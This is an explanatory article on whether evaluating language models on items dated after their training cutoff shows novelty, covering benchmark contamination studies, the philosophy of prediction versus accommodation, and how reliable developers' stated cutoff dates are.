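# Can evaluations built on events after the training cutoff establish novelty?

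## What is a post-cutoff evaluation, and why do researchers use one?

A post-cutoff evaluation, which some call a temporal holdout, tests an AI model on items newer than its training data. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model can answer questions, check claims or predict events without relying on memorised answers. A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist when its developer gathered the training text.

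A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text that its developer has gathered largely from the web. This text should contain nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. Training stores what the model learns in its parameters, which are numbers that normally stay fixed after release. A model without a search tool therefore has no later news to draw on, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that answers about more recent events may be inaccurate.

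### How test questions get into training data

Most tests of AI models are public. Researchers release a benchmark, a set of questions with an agreed method of scoring, so that other people can run it. This puts the questions, and usually the answers, on the web, where developers can collect them as training data for later models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways they get into training data. Developers scrape the repository that holds the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the solutions. Sets of worked examples for later training may include similar questions. Some people also add test items on purpose to raise a model's leaderboard ranking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers it likely that test items will end up in training data even when developers act in good faith.

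Contamination is knowledge from training that lets a model answer a test item without the ability the item is meant to test. Many authors use the word more narrowly, to mean that the test items themselves are in the training data.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by training small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark with 5,000 test problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems the models solved, but at around a hundred copies, scores rose sharply to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to near zero, about the same as for models that had never seen the test. The models had therefore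 memorised the solutions without learning to solve even altered versions of the same problems. The hundred-copy figure probably does not apply to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger, because larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, while adding fresh text reduced the gain.

Evidence from released models is less controlled but hard to dismiss. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four public base models, which have had only the main phase of training. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers recovered 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this way, along with the reference solutions and, in one case, a typing error from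 the original. The model's average over 20 benchmarks was 85.17, the highest of the four. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, the average fell to 68.55, the lowest. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems unaided, but the original average is clearly not a reliable measure of ability.

OpenAI stopped evaluating models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, for the same reason. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written bug fix or details of the problem statement word for word.

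How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to learn from the score. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the answers of 47 public models to original and reworded versions of the same questions. The models ranked almost identically on both versions, with a correlation of 0.997. Contamination seems to have raised the scores of these models, which date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, by similar amounts. But ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that rankings can change when one model was trained on far more of the test than its rivals. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether a model can do a task at all, which is the question that novelty bears on.

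### The inference from dates

The direct remedy would be to search the training data for the test items. That requires access to the data, which outsiders rarely have, and as Xiao and Cheng note, matching strings of words misses reworded copies. Dates offer a way round both obstacles. The reasoning goes:

1. The item is dated after the model's training cutoff.
2. So its answer was not in the training data.
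3. So a correct answer shows ability and not memory.

In the recent *BioStudyBench*, for example, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) tested whether AI agents can reach the findings of published medical studies by analysing public data. They began with 404,019 records in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, that first became public between July and September 2026. The latest training cutoff among the eight models they tested was June 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which removed 95 candidates that had come out earlier as preprints. They ended up with 25 tasks. An agent receives the research question, has to find and download the data itself, and can search only for records from before its cutoff.

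Besides relying on the dates, the researchers ran every task without data or tools, so that models could answer only from what they already had. The models still passed between 24% and 51% of tasks, compared with 56% to 95% when they had data and tools. The difference between the two runs is better evidence of analytical skill than the higher figure alone.

### Where the method came from

Testing on text from after the training period is older than today's chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, made the case for testing modern language models this way. The researchers trained a model on news and scientific abstracts from before the last months of 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents per collection from 2018 and 2019. They trained a second model on the same amount of text, including some from the test period but none of the test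 documents. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. On the largest news collection, the first model's perplexity was 21.33, 16% worse than the second model's 18.38; on the other two collections it was 6% and 8% worse. The first model's disadvantage grew as the test month got further from the end of the training period, and making the model 60% larger did not slow that growth.

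The 16% measures what a model loses by being out of date. It does not measure the effect of memorised test items, because neither model had seen them. But Lazaridou and colleagues also recommended testing on later text to avoid contamination, and post-cutoff evaluations have served both purposes since.

A new test does not stay new, because later models can train on it. Maintainers of dynamic benchmarks therefore refresh them regularly with newly published items. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes fact-checking benchmarks that add claims monthly or quarterly for this reason. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests how well models predict recent text, needs the same upkeep. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that only a few months of tasks are usable for the newest models, because their cutoffs are in mid-2026.

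### Three kinds of test

The simplest post-cutoff item is a dated factual question. Lazaridou and colleagues used the template "Who is the [government role] of [country/state] in [month/year]?" and found that accuracy on questions about 2019 fell substantially as they ended the training data earlier. If the month lies after the cutoff, a model without search can do little more than assume that the officeholder hasn't changed. Researchers can therefore use such questions to find where a model's knowledge stops, or to test whether a system with search can find and read a recent source. When Lazaridou and colleagues supplied the relevant news article with the question, a model trained to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions about 2009 as one trained to the end of 2009.

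A fact-checking system takes a claim, such as "The health ministry banned the sale of energy drinks to children last week", and labels it "supported", "refuted", or "not enough evidence". He and colleagues tested six models on 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. The latest training cutoff any developer had stated for these models was August 2025, for GPT-5.2. They took each claim from an article by professional fact-checkers and removed claims whose wording revealed the verdict, such as those starting with "a fake video". They define contamination more broadly than most, counting a claim as contaminated if the model already has enough knowledge to match the evidence the fact-checkers used, even if it never saw the claim.

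A fact-checking system with web search has to find evidence and weigh it. Without search, it can use only what it learned in training, so researchers run it both ways to check how much it could answer from memory. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark of claims about the contents of large databases, includes such a check. Its best-performing model, gpt-5-mini, got 37% of verdicts right without tools, close to the third expected from guessing among three verdicts.

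A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an AI system would earn a bronze medal or better at the International Mathematical Olympiad before the end of 2025. People had been betting on that question since May 2023 on Manifold Markets, a website where users trade on predictions. The case for novelty looks strongest for forecasting questions, because the answer does not yet exist when the question is asked.

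In a live test, researchers record a model's predictions before the events happen, then score them once the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it can take months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often run a backtest instead. They take questions that have already resolved, ask the system to forecast as if from an earlier date, and try to give it only what people knew on that date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a backtest in which the agent searches an archive. Using an archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the simulated forecast date has to fall after the training cutoff of every model in the test.

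Leakage is information about an outcome that reaches the model although the testers assume it is unavailable. It can come through training, search or the question itself. For training, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were between 5 and 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. The two groups contained different questions, so part of that gap may be due to difficulty. For search, *ForecastGym* (2026) compares evidence captured while a question was open with the results of searching afterwards, and counts how many of the later results leak the outcome.

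### How researchers score the answers

Forecasters usually receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The final score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest when p equals q. Honest reporting still leaves the q(1 − q) term, but a model that remembers the outcome can remove it by answering 0% or 100% and scoring 0. If it does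 this on 10 questions in 100 and averages 0.20 on the others, its overall score improves to 0.18 without any better forecasting.

Fact-checking studies often report macro-F1 alongside accuracy. For a verdict such as "refuted", precision is the share of the system's "refuted" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly refuted claims that the system labels "refuted". The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value of either pulls it down. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, which keeps a system from scoring well just by always giving the most common verdict. If 80 of 100 claims are false, 10 are true and 10 lack evidence, a system that always answers "refuted" is 80% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.89, 0 and 0, and its macro-F1 is only 0.30.

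### Where the inference can fail

Testers may be wrong to assume that a model's training data ends at its published cutoff. Developers publish the date to tell users when a model becomes unreliable, as Paleka and colleagues point out, and some models have knowledge of later events. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a report on a physics olympiad, adds that the date usually describes the main body of training text. Post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model responds, can use newer material, possibly including the test.

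An item dated after the cutoff can still contain old material. A rumour that fact-checkers investigated years ago may recirculate with a different city. A "new" mathematics problem may be a reworded textbook exercise, and the answer to a new question may follow from facts that have long been public. In other cases, the model gets the answer during the test, from a web page written after the event or from how the testers chose their questions.

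Scores from before and after the cutoff are hard to compare because the newer items may be harder or easier. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, includes 254 posted from May 2026 onwards and calls this slice "a useful check rather than a decisive test", partly for this reason.

A model may also answer correctly without relying on memory of the item or the ability under test. While building their benchmark, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. It still got the direction and statistical significance right for 83% of them, excluding studies that found no effect.

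## In what ways can a test item be new?

GPT-6 Sol could not have read most of the biomedical papers whose findings it guessed, so the papers were new to it. The findings were less new if it could work them out from older research. Someone who calls a test item "unseen" may mean that:

- the item first appeared after the training cutoff
- the event it concerns happened after the cutoff
- the answer appears nowhere in the training data
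- the answer does not follow from facts in the training data
- the model has not met this kind of problem before.

An item can have any of these properties without having the next one on the list. Suppose a model has no search tool and its training data ends on 30 June 2026. In September, a fact-checker reviews the claim that Paris built the Eiffel Tower for the Olympic Games. The claim is new, but many pages in the training data report that the tower opened for a world's fair in 1889. Real benchmarks contain such items. One claim that He and colleagues collected, dated 25 December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022, and the BBC reported it.

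An evaluator could ask the model on which day in August 2026 a total solar eclipse crossed Spain. The eclipse happened after the cutoff, but astronomers had published its date, 12 August, decades earlier. The evaluator could also ask how many days later the United States held its midterm elections. Probably nobody had written that number down before July 2026, but US law fixes the election date, 3 November, so the model can count the days and answer 83.

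A test item can have a new answer and still be a familiar kind of question. Text written by June 2026 does not determine whether the Bank of England changed its interest rate at its last meeting of that year, but the training data covers hundreds of earlier rate decisions, and a model can give a sensible probability from how often the rate changes. An unfamiliar kind of problem would be finding the best move in a given position of a board game invented in October, with rules unlike those of any existing game.

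The list is not ordered from less new to more new. A puzzle that someone wrote in 2019 and never published fails both date tests, but its answer appears nowhere in the training data. A forecasting question can also predate the cutoff even though its outcome comes after it, as with the Mathematical Olympiad question that opened on Manifold Markets two years before the event.

### Degrees of deduction and familiarity

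Two of the properties come in degrees. He and colleagues give the example of a November 2025 claim that Barron Trump, the US president's youngest son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could combine the old facts that Barron was born in 2006 and that the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. These facts prove only that he could not serve. Someone too young can still announce a campaign, so the model has to infer that the announcement is unlikely. Much reasoning from old facts works this way, so there is no sharp line between deducing an answer and estimating its probability.

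Test items also vary in how familiar they are to the model, and a recent date is weak evidence that an item is unfamiliar. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, tested ESM-2, a model from Meta that treats protein sequences much as a language model treats text and was trained on data from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of each sequence and had the model fill in the gaps. They then measured how far each protein was, in the model's internal representation, from its ten nearest neighbours among 10,000 older sequences. On a scale from 0 (identical to the older sequences) to 1 (nothing in common with them), the model's correct answers had a median of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.43. Most new entries in the database are relatives of old ones, so the proteins were not very new to the model even though they had only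 just been added.

The 0.17 is hard to interpret alone, because representations of this type often lie close together whatever the input. A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a comparison. Pizzochero and Ratti trained an image classifier to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from one hospital and tested it on unseen samples from another. The median distance from the training images was 0.11 for the samples it classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. So even among unseen samples, the model did better on those that more closely resembled its training data.

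Standard practice in machine learning does not aim for unfamiliar problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that together justify treating a test score as an estimate of performance on further items:

1. The test items are independent of the model, so the developer did not train on them, for example.
2. They are independent random samples from a single distribution, the same one that the further items come from.
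3. There are enough of them.

Every item can meet these conditions and still be of a familiar kind. The conditions also support conclusions only about more items like the ones in the test. Concluding that a model can reason in general requires evidence from other kinds of problems, which can be hard to get from a single benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that training on reworded copies of some of a benchmark's items can raise scores on its other items with little gain on related tests.

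Complete unfamiliarity is not a sensible goal either. Pizzochero and Ratti point out that if an input shared no patterns with the training data, a model could get it right only by luck.

### When deduction is the skill and when it is a shortcut

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether Barron Trump will be a senator by the end of 2029. A good forecaster recalls that senators must be at least 30, works out that he will be too young, and answers close to 0%. The test should reward this reasoning, because forecasting means drawing conclusions about unknown outcomes from known facts. If testers removed every question that old facts help answer, the remaining questions would be about as unpredictable as coin tosses.

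He and colleagues count the corresponding claim in their fact-checking benchmark as contaminated. That makes sense for measuring how well a system finds evidence, because a system that already holds the relevant facts can reach the verdict without finding any evidence. Their search records suggest that old knowledge does reduce the amount of searching. Gemini-3.0-Pro switched its search to a different aspect of the topic an average of 1.22 times per contaminated claim, compared with 1.54 times for other claims. It still searched on contaminated claims, however, and the difference may arise because claims about well-documented events are easier to search for.

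A test with a different purpose could keep the same claim. A newspaper choosing a fact-checking system may only want to know how often the system's verdicts will be right next month. Some of next month's claims will also be answerable from old facts, so removing such claims from the test would make the estimate less accurate. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and recommend stating that conclusion before looking for evidence that the test supports it.

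Factual questions can mislead testers about where a model's knowledge stops if the model can deduce the answers from earlier information. A model that gives the correct date for the August eclipse has not shown that it learned anything from August, because eclipse dates can be calculated in advance. Testers therefore need facts that nobody could have worked out beforehand, such as the score of a football match.

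### New to the model or new to the whole system

People rarely use a language model alone. A chatbot also has a system prompt, text that its operator places before the user's first message, and may have a search tool or notes from earlier conversations. If the operator writes the winner of last week's election into the system prompt, a question about the winner is new to the model but not to the chatbot. Even the current date provides some information, because a model told that it is December 2026 can infer that the November elections are over.

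The task again determines which parts of the system should lack the answer. In a forecasting test, no part should have access to the outcome. He and colleagues gave their fact-checking systems Google search, which returned the three most relevant pages for each query. In that design, the evidence should be missing from what the model learned in training but available to the search tool. If the tool also returns a professional fact-checker's article on the same claim, the system can copy the verdict.

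### Does evidence have to come after the theory?

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question about theories. Most people feel that a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one its author built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes several attempts to define what makes a fact new in the relevant way. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos used temporal novelty, which counts a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed.

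This definition is flawed because it makes the strength of evidence depend on when somebody happened to discover it. In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested instead that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve, even if people already knew it. Michael Gardner later distinguished this from a simpler idea, use-novelty, which Zahar's own example seemed to illustrate. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the theorist knew the fact and hoped to explain it.

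Zahar's example was the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. Newton's theory explains most of this motion by the pull of the other planets, but leaves about 45 ± 5 seconds of arc per century unexplained. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, adds 43 seconds per century. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859, so this result was not a prediction by the standard of temporal novelty. It can still count in full by the standard of use-novelty, provided that Einstein did not build the theory to get that number.

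The history complicates this example, because Einstein had Mercury in mind from early on. The Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* cites a 1907 letter in which he hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of his theory implied only 18 seconds. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how he kept quiet about this result and went on working on that version. In late 1915 he listed the 18 seconds among his reasons for having abandoned it. So Mercury was part of the problem he was trying to solve, and it helped him choose between theories. But general relativity has no adjustable number that he could have set to produce 43 seconds. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that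 historians still disagree about the case.

Critics such as Jarrett Leplin object that a theorist's hopes and intentions should not affect how well the evidence supports the theory. John Worrall's version of use-novelty avoids this problem because it depends on whether the theorist needed the fact, whatever role the fact actually played. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern cannot count as independent support for the wave theory, because the physicist needed it to fill in the missing number. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result does support the theory. On this view, Mercury's orbit counts in favour of general relativity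 as long as the theory can be reached without using it.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. The main challenge to this view is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, in which one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another recites the 99 results after seeing them. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. Most people would trust the first person more, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so that person probably has a reliable method. But Worrall is right that timing matters only indirectly here. If the first person had secretly seen the results, the success would not be evidence of such a method, even if everyone else learned the results later.

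Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a similar explanation of why prediction often seems better. Data contain random error, and someone who fits a theory too closely to known data will fit the error as well. A successful prediction is evidence that this has not happened. But if other people can judge directly whether the theory is too complicated for the data, the prediction adds nothing.

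### Where the comparison with a trained model holds

A test item's novelty depends on whether the developer used it in building the model, and none of Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions mentions a date. A date after the training cutoff is only indirect evidence that the developer did not use the item. Douglas and Magnus similarly argue that, for theories, it is fairly easy to check whether a prediction came before the evidence but harder to check whether a scientist used the evidence.

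The episode of the 18 seconds also has a counterpart in how developers choose a model to release. A developer might train ten versions of a model, test them all on the same benchmark and release the one with the highest score. The test items then influenced which model the public received, even though none of them entered the training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such dependence between the model and the test items does not always invalidate a score, although testers may need many more items to reach the same precision.

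In one respect, use-novelty is easier to apply to models than to theories. Leplin's objection about the theorist's state of mind largely disappears, because the developer could in principle look up whether an item was in the training data.

### Where it breaks

The comparison fails because a model that remembers the answer to a test question can simply repeat it, whereas Einstein could know about the 43 seconds and still have no theory that explained them. A model trained only on text from before 1915 could repeat the astronomers' figure if asked how much of Mercury's motion Newton's theory leaves unexplained. Remembering the figure would be of little help if the model were asked for a new theory of gravity from which it follows. Well-known evidence can therefore be a fair test of a theory, or of a model's ability to construct one, but it is a poor test of whether a model can find the answer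 to a question. So dates matter more for testing models than Zahar and Worrall thought they did for testing theories.

Pizzochero and Ratti also point out that Einstein's theory rested partly on general principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which did not come from the data on starlight or planets. These principles restricted what the theory could imply about new cases. A machine learning model, by contrast, starts with few subject-specific restrictions and learns nearly everything from patterns in its training data. They conclude that its correct answers on unseen but similar items are closer to fitting old evidence than to predicting new evidence. That seems too strict as a general standard for tests, since people also learn skills from examples and apply them to similar cases. But their argument is a good reason not to treat success on familiar kinds of problems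 as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### What evidence would establish each kind of novelty

| What is new | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The item appeared after the cutoff | The earliest date on which the item appeared anywhere, including drafts and earlier versions, and a check that the model's knowledge really ends before then |
| The event happened after the cutoff | A dated record of the event and the same check on the model's knowledge |
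| The answer appears nowhere in the training data | A search of all the data, including post-training data, for the answer in any wording. If the model fails without tools, that is weaker evidence, because it may have seen the answer and not recalled it |
| The answer does not follow from facts in the training data | Proof is rarely possible. Failed attempts by experts or strong models using only older sources are partial evidence, as is an outcome that depended largely on chance |
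| The kind of problem is unfamiliar | A search of the training data for problems that need the same method, and a measure of how closely the item resembles its nearest matches |
| No part of the system has the answer | A complete record of the system prompt, search results and any stored notes, or a forecast recorded before anyone knew the outcome |

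## How reliable is a model's training cutoff date?

An evaluator who relies on dates needs the model to contain nothing from after its training cutoff. But a model can pick up later facts after pretraining, the main phase of training. Even within pretraining, a single date gives little idea of how much text came from each period. Forecasting researchers still often assume that the cutoff is a hard limit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), for example, argues that models cannot have learned about later events in pretraining because developers announce when they collected their data.

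A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer states. Researchers distinguish this from the effective cutoff, which is the date when the model's knowledge of a given source or topic ends, as measured by tests.

### How developers state cutoffs in late 2026

OpenAI gives a single day for each model, such as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic publishes two dates. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a guide to the main developers' figures, explains that the "reliable knowledge cutoff" marks the period for which a model's knowledge is most extensive, while the "training data cutoff" covers a broader range of data. An evaluator needs the later of the two. The dates are the same for some models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 for both. For its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's overview gives only June 2026 and links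 to another page for the separate dates.

Other developers give only vague cutoffs, or none. *Re-Search* (2026), which tests whether models can work out the ideas in published papers by asking yes-or-no questions, needed cutoffs for six models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found only a statement that DeepSeek had collected some of the data no later than about May 2025. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it found no date. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues likewise found no date from Mistral.

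Evaluators also make mistakes when they record these dates. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives "early 2025" as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, about 20 months before the first forecasting question closed on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the model's training data runs to January 2026, so the gap was actually about seven months. The questions still closed after the cutoff, but with a narrower margin the same mistake could have let in questions whose answers were in the training data.

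### Old pages in new web crawls

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases snapshots of the web. A snapshot from 2023 also contains a lot of older text, including copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out a way to measure the effect on a model without seeing its training data:

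1. They chose about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening of each version (lower means better prediction).
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If P is a month's average, its rescaled value is (P − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

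The month that scores 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The idea is that a model trained mostly on the March 2020 version of an article will predict that wording better than earlier or later wording.

The method gave the expected result for three families of models, including Pythia, that were trained on the Pile. This public dataset includes the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and all three families best predicted versions from that month. RedPajama, a newer model, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

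Developers try to remove duplicates, but copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers get through. FalconRW's developers left out wikipedia.org, but the model still best predicted Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. The clearest evidence that duplicates affect a model's effective cutoff comes from two versions of Pythia. The version trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, had an earlier effective cutoff than the other version.

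These are old models, though *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the same code to five more. The method needs the probability that a model assigns to each word, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models.

Cheng and colleagues define the effective cutoff as the date of the version a model matches best. This date shows which version dominates the training data, but the data can also include later text. Someone asking RedPajama for tax advice would want to know that its information is mostly from 2019. But an evaluator could not assume that events after 2019 are new to the model, because it also trained on text from 2023.

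### Testing models on dated news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for the date when a model's knowledge ends by asking it about the news, a method that also works for commercial models. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven per week. They rejected questions that people could have answered in advance, such as the date of a public holiday. A typical question they kept was "On what date did the actor Adan Canto die?"

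The language model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then divided the series of scores into periods with different averages. It added a dividing date only if doing so improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty, which kept it from splitting the series at every random dip. The researchers also counted refusals, including replies of "I don't know".

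| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected drops in score | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |
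| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | 54% |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may reflect a first round of training that ended in early 2023, followed by a more limited update.

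OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has the largest gap between declared and detected cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues list its declared cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024. The detected drop is in September 2023, nine months before the model card's date. When the researchers prompted the model for its cutoff, it output September 2021. OpenAI had stated that date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so gpt-oss-120b may have been reproducing training data about the older model. Whatever the cause, a model's output about its own cutoff can't replace the developer's documentation.

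The September 2023 date doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is wrong. The model averaged only 0.72 even on events before the drop, perhaps because OpenAI focused its training data on science, coding and general knowledge. People also keep writing about an event for years, so any training set has less text about the last few months before its cutoff. A model that retained little news in general may have retained almost none from those months.

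The two Gemma models also suggest that a detected cutoff depends on more than the data. Google states the same cutoff for both, but the test puts the smaller model's last drop four months earlier. When a model answers even fewer questions correctly, the test can miss the boundary entirely. The algorithm found no drop for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose average score was 0.04.

### Which error spoils a test

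Suppose a developer reports a cutoff of 30 April and an evaluator uses questions about events from May to August. If the model's knowledge ends in February, it can't answer any of the questions from memory, though it may do worse because it is out of date, and the evaluator could also have used questions from March and April. If its knowledge runs to the end of June, it may have seen the answers to half the questions. Most of the gaps in the table are harmless because the model's knowledge ends before the reported cutoff.

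Some models may know about events after their stated cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores dropped again in April 2022, seven months after its stated cutoff, which suggests that it had some knowledge of the months between. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, tests whether a model uses knowledge of later events when asked to make decisions as if from an earlier date. *Re-Search* cites the audit's estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cutoff is July 2025, two months after the date DeepSeek gives. The audit's main measure changed when the same model ran at a different numerical precision, so a two-month difference is not strong evidence that DeepSeek's date is wrong.

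Post-training can add facts from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues mention people's ratings of a model's answers as one source, since developers collect them later than the main training text. Anthropic says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback and bug reports, as well as text generated by other models. A user's correction can mention recent news, and a model with a later cutoff can write about events that the new model's web data does not cover. Probably little news gets in this way, but a single fact can give away the answer to a test question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes choosing models by their cutoff as "a selection criterion, not proof" that post-training added nothing later. The paper also reports a search of the models' written reasoning for events that they should not have known about.

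Paleka and colleagues give a possible example of a model trained on information from after its stated cutoff. OpenAI states a cutoff of October 2023 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Asked when US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then added one line to the system prompt saying its cutoff was November 2023, and the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The date had become public on 8 November.

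The researchers doubt that this proves anything. The press had been reporting since early October that the White House was planning a meeting in San Francisco, so the model could have guessed the most likely day. A question about an unexpected event would have been more convincing, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023.

Even so, the example shows a weakness in testing models by asking about the news. Pęzik and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o and found a drop at the end of October 2023, matching OpenAI's date. But the model refused 99% of questions about later events. If OpenAI had trained it to decline questions about anything after October, the result would look the same whether or not its training data included the answers. Wrong answers and refusals therefore cannot confirm a reported cutoff, although correct answers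 about several unpredictable events can show that it is too early.

System prompts can also give a model information about events after its training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt for Anthropic's Claude chatbot that reportedly included the statement that Donald Trump "was inaugurated on January 20, 2025", although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Evaluators can avoid this by using the developer's programming interface instead of the public chatbot, since the interface lets them write the system prompt themselves.

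### Which date of the item to compare

Test items have several dates, and the choice between them can decide whether an item counts as new. Suppose a forecasting website asks whether a country's unemployment rate for June will be above 5%:

- 1 March: the question opens
- 30 June: the month in question ends
- 16 July: the statistics office publishes the rate
- 20 July: the website records the answer.

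The relevant date for comparison with the cutoff is the first day on which anyone could have read the answer. For a model with a cutoff of 5 July, the event is in the past, but no training text can contain the official figure, so using the event date would wrongly exclude the question. For a model with a cutoff of 18 July, the figure had already been public for two days, so using the date on which the website recorded the answer would wrongly include it.

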